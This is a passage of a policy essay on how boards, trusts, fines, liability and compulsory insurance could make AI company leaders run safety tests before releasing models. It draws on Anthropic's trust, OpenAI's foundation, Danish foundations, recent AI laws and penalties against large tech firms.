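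Anthropic did not expect the trust to interfere in everyday business. It gave the trust a task that closely matches the problem at the example company. The trust can ensure that Anthropic's leaders have reason to check their models for catastrophic risks, instead of putting "being the first to market above all other objectives".

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, in consultation with Anthropic. By October 2026 only one of the original five remained, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation. The other three trustees at that point were Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. One seat was empty.

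The trustees now elect one another, so no founder can simply install a friend. But nobody outside the trust and the company has a say in who joins, and the trustees may know much less about AI than the people they supervise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the trust looked more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. Kevin Frazier, director of a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

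The trust also needs to fill all four of its seats to have a majority. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reported in October that the trust had not yet replaced him. The trust had then chosen only three of the six remaining directors. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. Dario Amodei could therefore have decided a tied vote on releasing a model, but not one on dismissing him.

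Accounts differ on whether the trust can stop a decision directly. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), Bilanz's German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could block important decisions. Anthropic wrote in 2023 only that the trust must receive notice of certain actions that would significantly change the company. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Both accounts can be true if the trust responds to a notice by asking its directors to vote against the plan, or by replacing them with people who will.

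It is also hard to establish who could change or abolish the trust. In 2023 Anthropic expected the trustees to agree to most changes, but said a large enough majority of stockholders could alter the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to grow as the trust gained power. The lawyers who designed the trust called this override a failsafe in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). loops found no such override in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

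Mowshowitz read Anthropic's 2026 prospectus as allowing the co-founders to overrule the trust if the employees support them. Employees other than the co-founders have their own class of shares, which votes only on certain matters. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has given its staff a formal part in the kind of dispute that OpenAI's staff won by threatening to leave. That could protect the company from reckless trustees, but it could equally protect popular founders from careful trustees, since employees who own shares stand to lose money if the trust delays a product.

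The prospectus leaves open who decides whether to release a dangerous model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to leave release decisions to the board. Anthropic's executives might therefore be able to release a model without a vote by any director the trust had chosen.

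KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that the board does have a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both, so it has a way to get information about risky releases. KSL also reported that Anthropic qualifies for some of the same Nasdaq exemptions as SpaceX because the trust elects most of the board. The company has used one to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on a nominating committee that would otherwise have only independent directors.

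### Foundations that own companies in Denmark

AI companies have had these structures for only a few years, but Danish foundations have controlled large businesses for more than a century. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the brewer Carlsberg since the 1880s. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the drug maker Novo Nordisk, a stake similar to the OpenAI Foundation's, but holds about 77% of the votes.

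In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that listed Danish companies owned by foundations did at least as well as other listed Danish companies, even though economists might expect them to do badly because no owner gains personally from monitoring their managers. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen and three colleagues found that foundation-owned companies also borrowed less, changed their managers less often and survived longer.

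Part of the difference in survival may arise because founders usually give a business to a foundation after it has succeeded, and successful businesses are more likely to last. The researchers also measured profits and survival, not safety, and a company can last for a hundred years while harming people who are not its customers.

In a finding that bears directly on OpenAI, Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen reported in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013) that foundation-owned companies performed better when the foundation was more separate from the company, for instance when fewer people sat on both boards. This may be because foundation directors find it easier to judge managers whose decisions they took no part in. But the link does not prove that separation helps, since better companies might be the ones that can afford separate boards.

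These foundations can use their power. In October 2025 Novo Nordisk's chairman and six other directors agreed to leave after a dispute with the foundation, which wanted faster and deeper changes to the board. The foundation's chairman then became the company's chairman. The staff did not leave for a competitor, and the company kept operating. But the foundation was trying to improve a struggling business, which many investors also wanted. A foundation that stopped a profitable release would be acting against those investors' wishes.

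Denmark's foundation-owned companies also differ from American AI companies in legal oversight, funding and leadership. A Danish government authority supervises foundations that own businesses and can remove their board members in some circumstances. A foundation generally needs official permission to change its purpose. Breweries and drug companies can usually pay for their growth from their own profits, whereas AI companies have raised enormous sums from outsiders who may demand influence in return. In most of the Danish cases the founder died long ago, so the foundation restrains hired managers, who have much less power over their staff than Altman had in 2023.

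### What an effective check would need

Boards and trusts have an advantage over fines when a leader cares mostly about control, because they can threaten his job. The founder of the example company would gain $210 million in all from skipping the test. If he values control at $3 billion, a 7% chance of losing it for good would cancel that gain. At a 5% chance, his expected loss would be $150 million, so he would still skip the test. The directors therefore don't have to be certain to remove him, but he must believe that they might and that he would not be reinstated within a week.

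That threat is real only if the leader does not choose the people who judge him. Anthropic's trust now comes closer to this than OpenAI's foundation, whose board grew out of the one that Altman and the old directors agreed on while negotiating his return. But independent trustees with no financial interest in a company will not mind if it is fined, so a legislator who wants to influence them has to give them legal duties.

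The overseers also need information from sources other than the leader. Toner said in 2024 that OpenAI's board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, so a power to halt releases would not have helped it. A rule that no new model may be released until the safety committee has had the test results for, say, two weeks would prevent this. If the founder released a model without sharing the results, directors could easily prove a breach.

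Overseers must be able to dismiss the chief executive quickly. OpenAI's board can do this, and the foundation can replace the board if it refuses. At Anthropic, the trustees would have to persuade their four directors to act or replace them first. The example company has no such body, and the founder could vote out any director who tried.

The directors will not dare to make the decision unless the company can survive it. Mowshowitz calculated from the prospectus that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, which would cover a long delay at most companies. But he put its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and it would have to pay those bills even without a new model to sell. Amazon and Google, as suppliers and large shareholders, could also pressure a cautious board, much as Microsoft pressured OpenAI's board in 2023.

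The OpenAI Foundation's directors might conclude in good faith that its mission required a release, because halting it could reduce the money the foundation has for charity. At a valuation of $852 billion, the foundation's 26% stake would be worth about $220 billion. If halting the release reduced the company's value by a tenth, the foundation would lose about $22 billion that it could have spent on charity.

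Finally, outsiders must be able to act when the overseers do nothing. Tallarita pointed out that usually only state attorneys general can enforce the duties of a nonprofit's directors, and that their offices have too few staff to watch closely. He wanted AI companies to give outsiders the power and a strong incentive to enforce the companies' missions. If Musk had sued OpenAI in time, his case might have shown how far a donor can enforce a nonprofit's mission.

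Anthropic's trust seems weakest on enforcement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the trust's designers as saying that the company and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough can enforce the trust. But the trust exists partly to restrain the company and its stockholders, who have little reason to sue if the trustees are too lenient. OpenAI has made written commitments to two attorneys general, who could demand them only because OpenAI began as a charity. The example company was never a charity, so a legislature would have to give some public official the power to enforce its safety commitments.

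## How large a fine would have to be

An official who wants to enforce an AI company's safety commitments will usually have to rely on a fine. California, New York and the European Union have written fines into their AI laws, and California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The founder of the example company wants to be first as well as rich, so a fine would have to exceed $5 billion to deter him, and might have to exceed $21 billion.

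### Working out the sum

In Becker's model, a fine deters a company that cares only about profit if pF > G, where F is the fine, p is the chance of having to pay it and G is the company's gain from the offence. The example company would gain $0.5 billion by skipping the safety test and has a 50% chance of paying, so the fine must exceed $1 billion.

The same $1 billion fine would deter a founder who wanted only money, even though he owns just 2% of the company. His share of the gain is $10 million. The fine would cost him $20 million, but he has an even chance of escaping it, so his expected loss is also $10 million. His small stake reduces his gain and his loss by the same proportion, so it does not weaken the fine.

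A small stake becomes a problem when the founder also gains something that he does not share. Being first is worth $0.2 billion to him. Call this personal gain B, and call his share of the equity s. By skipping the test he gains sG + B, and he can expect to lose spF. The fine deters him only if spF > sG + B, and dividing both sides by s gives

pF > G + B/s.

In the example company, B/s is $0.2 billion divided by 0.02, or $10 billion. The expected fine must therefore exceed $10.5 billion. Because the chance of having to pay is 50%, the fine itself must exceed $21 billion. The founder's share of a $21 billion fine is $420 million, so his expected loss is $210 million, the same amount he would gain by skipping the test.

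This calculation assumes that the founder minds losing the company's money only to the extent that it is his own. But he may also want the company to have money because it pays for chips and researchers. Let r be the amount he would pay out of his own pocket to give the company one more dollar for his aims. If r is 0.08, he would give up eight cents. Each dollar the company loses then costs him s + r, and each dollar it gains is worth the same to him, so the condition becomes

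pF > G + B/(s + r).

If r is 0.08, then s + r is 0.10, the personal gain adds only $2 billion to the expected fine, and the fine must exceed $5 billion.

| Chance of paying | Founder wants only money | Founder wants to be first, r = 0.08 | Founder wants to be first, r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $10.5 billion |
| 50% | $1 billion | $5 billion | $21 billion |
| 10% | $5 billion | $25 billion | $105 billion |

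Whether a fine deters the founder depends on his own estimate of p. If he is confident that nobody will notice the missing test, he may put p at 10% when it is really 50%, and a $21 billion fine will not stop him.

### Why the stake and the company's needs matter

When r is zero, a founder with 2% of the equity loses only $1 of every $50 the company is fined, so each dollar of personal gain adds $50 to the expected fine required. For a founder with 46%, about what Musk owns of SpaceX, the fine would have to be about $1.9 billion. If the founder of the example company gave four-fifths of his shares to charity and did not mind what the charity lost, the required fine would be $101 billion. No fine would be large enough for a chief executive with no shares.

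Dividing by s also magnifies mistakes. If an official's estimate of the founder's personal gain is off by $0.1 billion, the fine will be $10 billion too small or too large.

The value of r depends on what the company could do with another dollar. Suppose two leaders are equally eager to build the most capable model. The first runs a company that cannot afford all the computing power it needs, so a $5 billion fine would mean a smaller model or a later one. The second runs a company with more cash than it can spend on chips, because suppliers have sold out, so the same fine would not take away anything he wants. The first leader may therefore mind the fine much more, even if he cares no more about personal wealth than the second.

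A company with large cash reserves may still have no money to spare, since it may have promised even more to suppliers of computing power, as Anthropic has. To estimate r, an official would need to look at such commitments and at whether the leader had ever put his own money into the work without asking for shares in return.

The value of r probably also rises with the size of the fine. A company will cancel its least useful projects first, so losing the tenth billion should hurt more than losing the first. The formula treats r as constant, so it may overstate the largest fines in the table. But fines would still tend to have the least effect on the richest companies, which may also have the most capable models.

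### What the statutes allow

Under SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, a large developer must pay up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). Only the state's attorney general can sue for the money.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law does not prescribe a particular test, so skipping one would not always be a violation. The founder of the example company would break the law if he skipped a test that his own framework promised, or if he misled the public about skipping a test. He could weaken the framework, provided he published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

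New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one (*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*). As in California, the company, not its chief executive, pays the fine.

The European Union's AI Act has a much higher limit. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently. The example company's revenue is $50 billion, so its maximum fine is $1.5 billion.

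| Law | Maximum fine on the example company | Expected fine at a 50% chance | Founder's share of the expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $0.5 million | $10,000 |
| New York, RAISE Act, one repeat violation | $3 million | $1.5 million | $30,000 |
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | $750 million | $15 million |

The European maximum fine would deter a founder who wanted only money, because the expected fine exceeds the company's gain by $250 million, but it would not deter one who also wanted to be first. To deter that founder, the cap would have to be at least 10% of revenue if r is 0.08, and 42% if r is zero. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce them, so a company can reasonably expect to pay less than the maximum.

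A revenue-based cap on fines works poorly for AI companies because investors value them for what they may earn in the future. The example company is worth 20 times its annual revenue, so the maximum European fine is only 0.15% of its value.

Legislators in California and New York both considered larger penalties. A California Assembly analysis records that SB 53's maximum fine was originally $10 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's maximums were also cut, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. None of these sums would have come close to deterring the example company's founder.

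An earlier, more ambitious California bill, SB 1047, would have tied penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train a model, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The limit was 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. If the computing power cost $10 billion, a first fine could have reached $1 billion. The advantage of this method is that the penalty grows as models become more expensive, even if the company has no revenue yet.

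Small penalties can also add up to a very large fine if a court counts many violations. In September 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Facebook had deceived users about privacy and counted more than 43 million violations of state law (Schuettler, 2026, *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*). The state asked for the maximum of $5,000 per violation, or more than $215 billion in total, but the jury left the amount to the judge, who could award far less. Under SB 53, however, one skipped test would probably produce only a few violations, because the law's duties concern documents, public statements and serious incidents. A legislature could change this by counting each day that an untested model remained on sale, or each customer who used it, as a separate violation.

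### What happened after large fines

Facebook's 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, comes close to a real test of the $5 billion figure. Facebook's 2018 revenue was $55.8 billion, slightly more than the example company's, and Mark Zuckerberg had voting control. The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook had broken a 2012 order by deceiving users about who could see their personal information. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, nearly 20 times the previous record for a privacy penalty anywhere.

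Facebook also accepted a 20-year order that created an independent privacy committee of the board, whose members only a supermajority of directors could remove, and compliance officers whom Zuckerberg could not dismiss. An outside assessor would check the company's privacy programme every two years. Zuckerberg had to certify every quarter that the company was complying with the programme, and a false certificate would expose him to civil and criminal penalties. MPR News (2019) reported that some experts had expected the FTC to fine him or seriously limit his authority. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement.

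The company later set up the new committee and privacy programme, but the FTC alleged in 2023 that it had not fully complied with the order, which the company disputed. In August 2026 the company, by then called Meta, agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, including that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to teenagers. According to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026), the states also argued that Meta had routinely collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent.

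A $5 billion fine evidently did not keep Facebook out of further legal trouble. The fine may still have improved how the company treats privacy, since nobody can observe what it would have done without the order. The New Mexico verdict is weak evidence that the company relapsed, because the case centred on a data breach that became public in 2018, before the settlement.

The $17 billion payment shows that a sum close to $21 billion is possible, but it was only 8.5% of Meta's 2025 revenue, whereas $21 billion is 42% of the example company's. Meta's shares rose about 1% on the day of the settlement. The News International's *Meta's stock rose after an $18bn settlement* (2026) attributed the rise to relief that Meta had avoided a trial and kept its method of targeting ads. Meta had said in a court filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, which legal experts considered unlikely or impossible.

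Investors had known about the lawsuit since 2023, and the share price already reflected what they expected to lose, so the rise does not show that the settlement cost them nothing.

In December 2025, the European Commission fined Musk's social network X a much smaller amount, €120 million. It was the first penalty under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* lists three breaches: misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate public database of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. SpaceX now owns X, so Musk's share of such a fine would be around €50 million, a tiny part of his wealth.

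X nevertheless agreed to change some of its practices. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (July 2026) reports that X will improve its advertising database and give eligible researchers free access to public data. X has six months to make the changes and must then pay for an independent audit. A board of national regulators found the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points. The threat of further penalties if the violations continued probably did more to persuade X than the original €120 million fine.

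X also asked an EU court to annul the fine, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department backed its case. It was the second time in three months that the department had intervened to defend one of Musk's companies (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Such political support reduces p, because a company pays only if the authorities catch it and the courts uphold the fine. If the chance of detection is 80% and the chance that the courts uphold the fine is 62.5%, the chance of paying is 50%.

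Fines on other founder-controlled companies have also tended to change the practice being punished without making the company noticeably more cautious elsewhere. In 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.3 billion for using its Android phone software to protect its search engine. Google stopped requiring phone makers in Europe to install its search app to get its app store, and later let users choose among search engines. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over a different business, advertising technology. The Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 for making users either accept personalised advertising or pay. By December Meta had promised to let Europeans choose less personalised advertisements.

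These cases all took years, and delay weakens a fine further. If the founder of the example company discounts future money at 10% a year, a dollar due in five years is worth 62 cents to him or her today, and the threshold rises from $21 billion to about $34 billion. A founder who expects AI to transform the economy before the case ends may care even less about the fine.

### When a small fine is worse than none

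Some economists fear that a small fine can increase the behaviour it is meant to discourage. Their main evidence is *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which used ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, to test the effect of fining parents who collected their children late.

The researchers recorded the number of late parents for four weeks. Six centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child, less than $3 at the time, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. The other four served as a comparison, with no fine. Over the following weeks, lateness roughly doubled at the six centres and changed little at the others. After 12 weeks the centres dropped the fine, but lateness did not return to its old level over the next four weeks.

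Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents had not known how teachers would respond to frequent lateness, and they learned from the fine that the worst consequence was a small payment. The fine may also have let parents who had felt guilty about imposing on a teacher think of the extra time as a service they had bought.

Either explanation could apply to a $1 million penalty. A founder who had regarded the safety test as a duty might come to see skipping it as an option the company could easily afford. Repealing the penalty might not restore his sense of duty.

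But ten nurseries are a small sample, and a parent who knows the teacher is in a different position from a founder advised by lawyers. The study tested only one small fine, so it does not show that large ones backfire. Parents would presumably have arrived on time if lateness had cost them a month's wages. The founder of the example company also already has a strong reason to skip the test, so a fine may have little guilt to remove.

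### More than a cost of business

If a fine is the only consequence, the founder of the example company can treat it as just another cost of doing business, as critics often say companies do. He can pay $1 million from the company's account and release the model. But a case that ends in a fine can also force a company to disclose documents, subject it to a court order and turn its investors against its leader.

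These consequences can be added to the formula. Suppose that if the authorities succeed, the founder also suffers a personal loss D, such as disgrace or a monitor who restricts what he can do. The case now deters him if

(s + r)pF + pD > (s + r)G + B.

With the European maximum of $1.5 billion and r at zero, his expected loss from the fine is $15 million, against a gain of $210 million. D must exceed $390 million to make up the difference. That is about an eighth of the $3 billion that control may be worth to him, so a finding that seriously reduced his freedom to run the company could deter him even though the fine could not.

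Disclosure can embarrass a leader before any official proposes a penalty. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and protects employees who report violations to the attorney general. Strine argues that corporate leaders behave more responsibly under public scrutiny. But California keeps companies' reports of serious safety incidents out of public records, so their leaders may avoid embarrassment in the cases that matter most.

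A settlement can also let a leader avoid scrutiny. Zuckerberg was expected to testify in the states' trial, but the $17 billion agreement ended it before he did. In 2019 Facebook paid its $5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. There is no proof that either settlement was meant to protect him, but a founder who fears public questioning has a reason to settle when other shareholders will pay most of the cost. An attorney general who wants to influence such a founder could insist on a public account of what happened and accept less money in return.

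Facebook's shareholders sued Mark Zuckerberg and other directors, alleging among other things that the company had overpaid the FTC to spare him personal liability. The defendants settled for $190 million on the second day of the trial, in July 2025, so no court decided whether the allegation was true. SpaceX has adopted Texas rules that would make it much harder for its shareholders to bring such a case.

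Investor anger has less effect on a founder nobody can outvote. Meta's investors hardly reacted to the 2026 settlement, though The Irish Times' *Investors shrug, but Meta’s $17bn payout comes with a reputational cost* (2026) noted research suggesting that a company's reputation can matter to investors in the longer term.

Orders affect a company more directly than fines because they specify what it must do next. Meta's settlement requires it to limit children's daily time on its apps and stop sending them notifications during school hours. According to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026), the agreement links these reforms to similar action by TikTok and YouTube. An AI company leader who fears falling behind might likewise accept a restriction more readily if it also bound his rivals.

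### When a fine would be enough

A fine as large as Europe allows should be enough to deter a leader who mainly wants money, if the authorities have a good chance of making the company pay. It may also deter a leader with other motives whose company badly needs the cash. In the example company, deterring a founder with r at 0.08 takes a fine above $5 billion when the chance of paying is 50%, but only $2.5 billion when payment is certain. The European cap would then have to rise from 3% to just over 5% of revenue, which is much more realistic than raising it to 42%.

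Legislators can make a fine more likely to be paid by making violations easy to prove. If the law required every developer to give a regulator the results of a specified test before releasing a model, the regulator would know on the day of release if any were missing. The developer could still challenge the fine in court, but it would have much less to argue about.

The maximum European fine would also be enough if the other shareholders could outvote the founder, because the expected fine is more than they would gain from skipping the test.

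Even a fine of the right size punishes a company only after it has broken the rule. This is acceptable for a late report or a missing document, because the company can correct the mistake and the fine will discourage another. But a fine is a poor safeguard against a catastrophic release, since a founder who wrongly believes that his model is safe, or that nobody will find out about the missing test, may release it anyway. To prevent that, an official would need the power to act before the release.

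## What liability and insurance add

A company that skips a required safety test can owe a fine even if the untested model never hurts anyone. Under liability, the company owes nothing unless the model does harm, and then it owes the full amount of the damage. California could fine the example company at most $1 million for breaking a promise to run the test. If the model then shut down a payment system and cost its users $5 billion, they could claim $5 billion.

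The victims also bring the case themselves. A founder with friends in government may hope that officials will drop an investigation or even take his side in court, as the US Justice Department did for X, but he has much less chance of persuading thousands of strangers who have lost money to drop their claims. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* counted a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has sued several AI companies, suggested that firms like his can act almost like "private attorneys general" while Congress is deadlocked.

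For a leader who cares about his reputation, the worst part of a lawsuit may be discovery, when each side can demand the other's emails, test results and sworn testimony before trial. Musk's case against OpenAI put Greg Brockman's private journal in the newspapers. A founder who would hardly notice a $5 billion payment might still run a safety test to keep messages about skipping it from becoming public. As in a government case, he can avoid this exposure by settling early, and victims who need money will often accept a confidential agreement.

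### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

American law already applies strict liability to some activities that stay dangerous even when done carefully, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for treating the development of the most advanced AI in much the same way. Ryan Calo, another law professor, told Axios that courts are unlikely to do this under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, victims would have to show that the company's testing, monitoring or safeguards were inadequate, and nobody has yet settled what counts as adequate testing of an AI model.

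Proving negligence may be easier than it sounds. Anat Lior of Drexel University pointed out in the same article that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software. The example company's victims would have an even simpler case, because the law required a test and the founder skipped it.

### When the harm is bigger than the company

Both rules work badly if the company cannot pay. Economists call a person or company judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the harm it may cause. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) pointed out that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 judgment like a $30,000 one, since he loses $30,000 either way. He also described an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident there could do billions of dollars of damage, but the utility will count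 only the $100 million it could lose.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, put the problem in a formula. A person facing strict liability chooses the amount of care, x, that minimises

x + p(x) × min(y, h),

where p(x) is the chance of an accident, h is the harm and y is what the person owns. Society would want him to minimise x + p(x) × h. The two sums are the same until the harm exceeds his assets, and after that he takes too little care.

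Suppose the example company's untested model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but shareholders cannot lose more than the company's $1 trillion value, so their expected loss is only $1 billion. The founder, who owns 2% of the company, bears $20 million of that loss, and skipping the test is worth $210 million to him.

Shareholders who cared only about money would still pay $0.5 billion for the test if it removed the danger completely, because they would avoid an expected loss of $1 billion, but few tests are that effective. If this one halved the risk, it would reduce the public's expected harm by $5 billion. Under strict liability, though, it would save the shareholders only $0.5 billion, which is what it costs them. They would have no financial reason to pay for a safeguard that limited a $10 trillion disaster to $2 trillion,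 because either one would wipe out the company.

Shavell found that this problem is smaller under negligence. If a court accepted the test as reasonable care, running it would free the company from liability, so the shareholders would save the full $1 billion. The founder's share of the saving would rise from $10 million to $20 million, which is still far too little to change his mind.

No one could be held liable for the largest disasters. If an AI system killed most of humanity, no court would be left to award damages and few people would be left to collect them. The founder would have every reason to fear such an event, but liability law would not add to those reasons.

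### Charging for the catastrophe that did not happen

Weil writes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He proposes charging companies for the risk of such disasters before they happen, when smaller accidents occur. Courts can already add punitive damages to a victim's compensation, usually to punish outrageous conduct. Weil would have them do so when an AI system causes a limited harm that could have been a catastrophe, and base the sum on the catastrophe the company risked.

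At the example company, a $10 trillion disaster would leave its victims at least $9 trillion short. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the expected shortfall is $9 billion. Suppose the same release also has a 10% chance of causing a lesser accident, which does $100 million of damage and reveals the greater danger. A court would have to award $90 billion in punitive damages after that accident to make the company's expected payment $9 billion. The company is valuable enough to raise that much. Its shareholders already faced an expected loss of $1 billion from the disaster itself, so their expected losses would now total about $10 billion, as much as the public's.

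Weil's damages would easily deter a founder who wanted only money. They fall just short of the $10.5 billion needed to deter one who also wants to be first and does not care about the company's losses. If he values each dollar the company holds as much as eight cents of his own money, the threshold is $2.5 billion and the damages would deter him.

The proposal also relies on a small accident happening first. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepted that companies might work hard to prevent minor accidents but do little about catastrophic risk. His answer is to make the award depend heavily on how closely the two risks are connected. A company would pay most for an accident if preventing it would also have made a catastrophe less likely.

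A court would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If an expert persuaded the jury that the risk was one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the award would fall from $90 billion to $9 billion, so each side would look for experts whose estimates suited it. A founder who is sure that his model is safe will expect the jury to agree with him, so he may give the threat of damages little weight.

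American courts could not normally award either sum today. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, which would limit them to about $900 million for a $100 million accident. That limit comes from the Constitution, so Congress could not repeal it.

### Compulsory insurance

In a February 2026 talk at Harvard College, Weil planned to combine punitive damages with strict liability and a duty to carry insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. Insurance can make a company pay in advance for harm it could never pay for afterwards. In Shavell's example, a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm, so the expected harm is $10,000. Without insurance, he expects to lose only $1,000. If he has to buy $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000, so he pays for half of the expected harm instead of a tenth.

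Whether insurance makes a policyholder more careful depends on whether the insurer can check his precautions and charge him less for taking them. If it can't, it will charge him the same whatever he does, and he may take less care than he did without insurance, because somebody else now pays for his accidents. An AI company's insurer would therefore need to see the company's test results and probably send its own inspectors.

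A founder who cares little about money may simply pay the premium. If the law required $100 billion of cover, a fair premium for the one-in-a-thousand disaster would be $100 million, and he would bear $2 million of it. But if the law forbids releasing a model without cover, and no insurer will cover an untested one, he must run the test or give up being first. Insurers, whom he did not appoint and cannot vote out, then decide whether he can release the model, and they lose their own money if they are wrong.

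Most compulsory insurance laws would not give insurers this power over the founder. Shavell found that they usually let a company count its own assets towards the required amount, and the example company has a good chance of showing that it could find $100 billion. Legislators would have to require even a company that rich to buy cover from an independent insurer. They might also have to require cover before a company trains a model or uses it internally. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) notes that recent incidents have raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing. An insurer can only refuse a policy, so if the founder released the model without one, a public official would have to stop him.

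Shavell also considered making other companies liable if they have assets at stake and some control over whoever causes the harm. Cloud providers fit this description well. A provider that expected to pay part of the damages could refuse to run an untested model, and its refusal would hurt a founder who wants to be first much more than the damages would.

### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear operators must have financial cover to hold a licence, so an operator that loses its cover risks losing the right to run its plant. In much of Europe, the Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear accidents, arranges cover in layers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states together.

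Governments can limit an industry's liability when insurers won't fully cover it, as the United States did for nuclear power. In the 1950s, private insurance could not cover a serious accident, and companies were reluctant to build reactors without protection. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), caps liability for radiation damage at the maximum insurance available to the industry. The leader of an AI company that insurers had turned away could ask for a similar cap, and a government worried about falling behind China might well agree to it.

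One part of the American nuclear liability system might suit AI particularly well. If an accident at one plant costs more than its own insurance will pay, the operators of all the other large reactors must contribute, up to a fixed amount each, so they have a financial reason to worry about one another's safety. AI companies understand their rivals' work better than most insurers do, and a founder who wants his peers' respect may listen to them more readily than to a regulator.

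Insurers also know much less about AI than about reactors. A reactor may run for decades with the same basic design, while AI companies release new models every few months. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns of disputes over what counts as an AI incident and how much cover each kind of incident should require.

### What insurers offered in 2025 and 2026

Insurers covered some AI risks on a small scale, and several moved to exclude them. The Financial Times reported in late 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though people familiar with the policy disagreed about the amount. The example company would gain more than $300 million by skipping one test. The newspaper also reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from some policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording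 for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. But a few specialist firms began selling cover for AI errors, some with backing from insurers at Lloyd's of London.

A reader of Nottingham's essay wrote that even the largest insurers don't want to insure AI providers, and quoted a warning about "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". House fires usually happen one at a time, so premiums from thousands of homeowners pay for the few houses that burn. A fault in a popular AI model, by contrast, could hurt thousands of policyholders on the same day.

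A law that required $100 billion of insurance might therefore stop careful companies as well as careless ones, at least until insurers or governments could fund that much cover. Legislators who wanted to stop only untested releases would have to start with a smaller amount. The size of the policy matters less than the insurer's freedom to refuse to sell it, but an insurer with only $300 million at risk will not inspect a company as thoroughly as one that could lose billions.

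### The case for liability in 2026

Victims can sue under existing law while legislators debate new rules. That has helped make liability popular with people who agree on little else about AI. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants to use lawsuits instead of new rules to keep AI safe.

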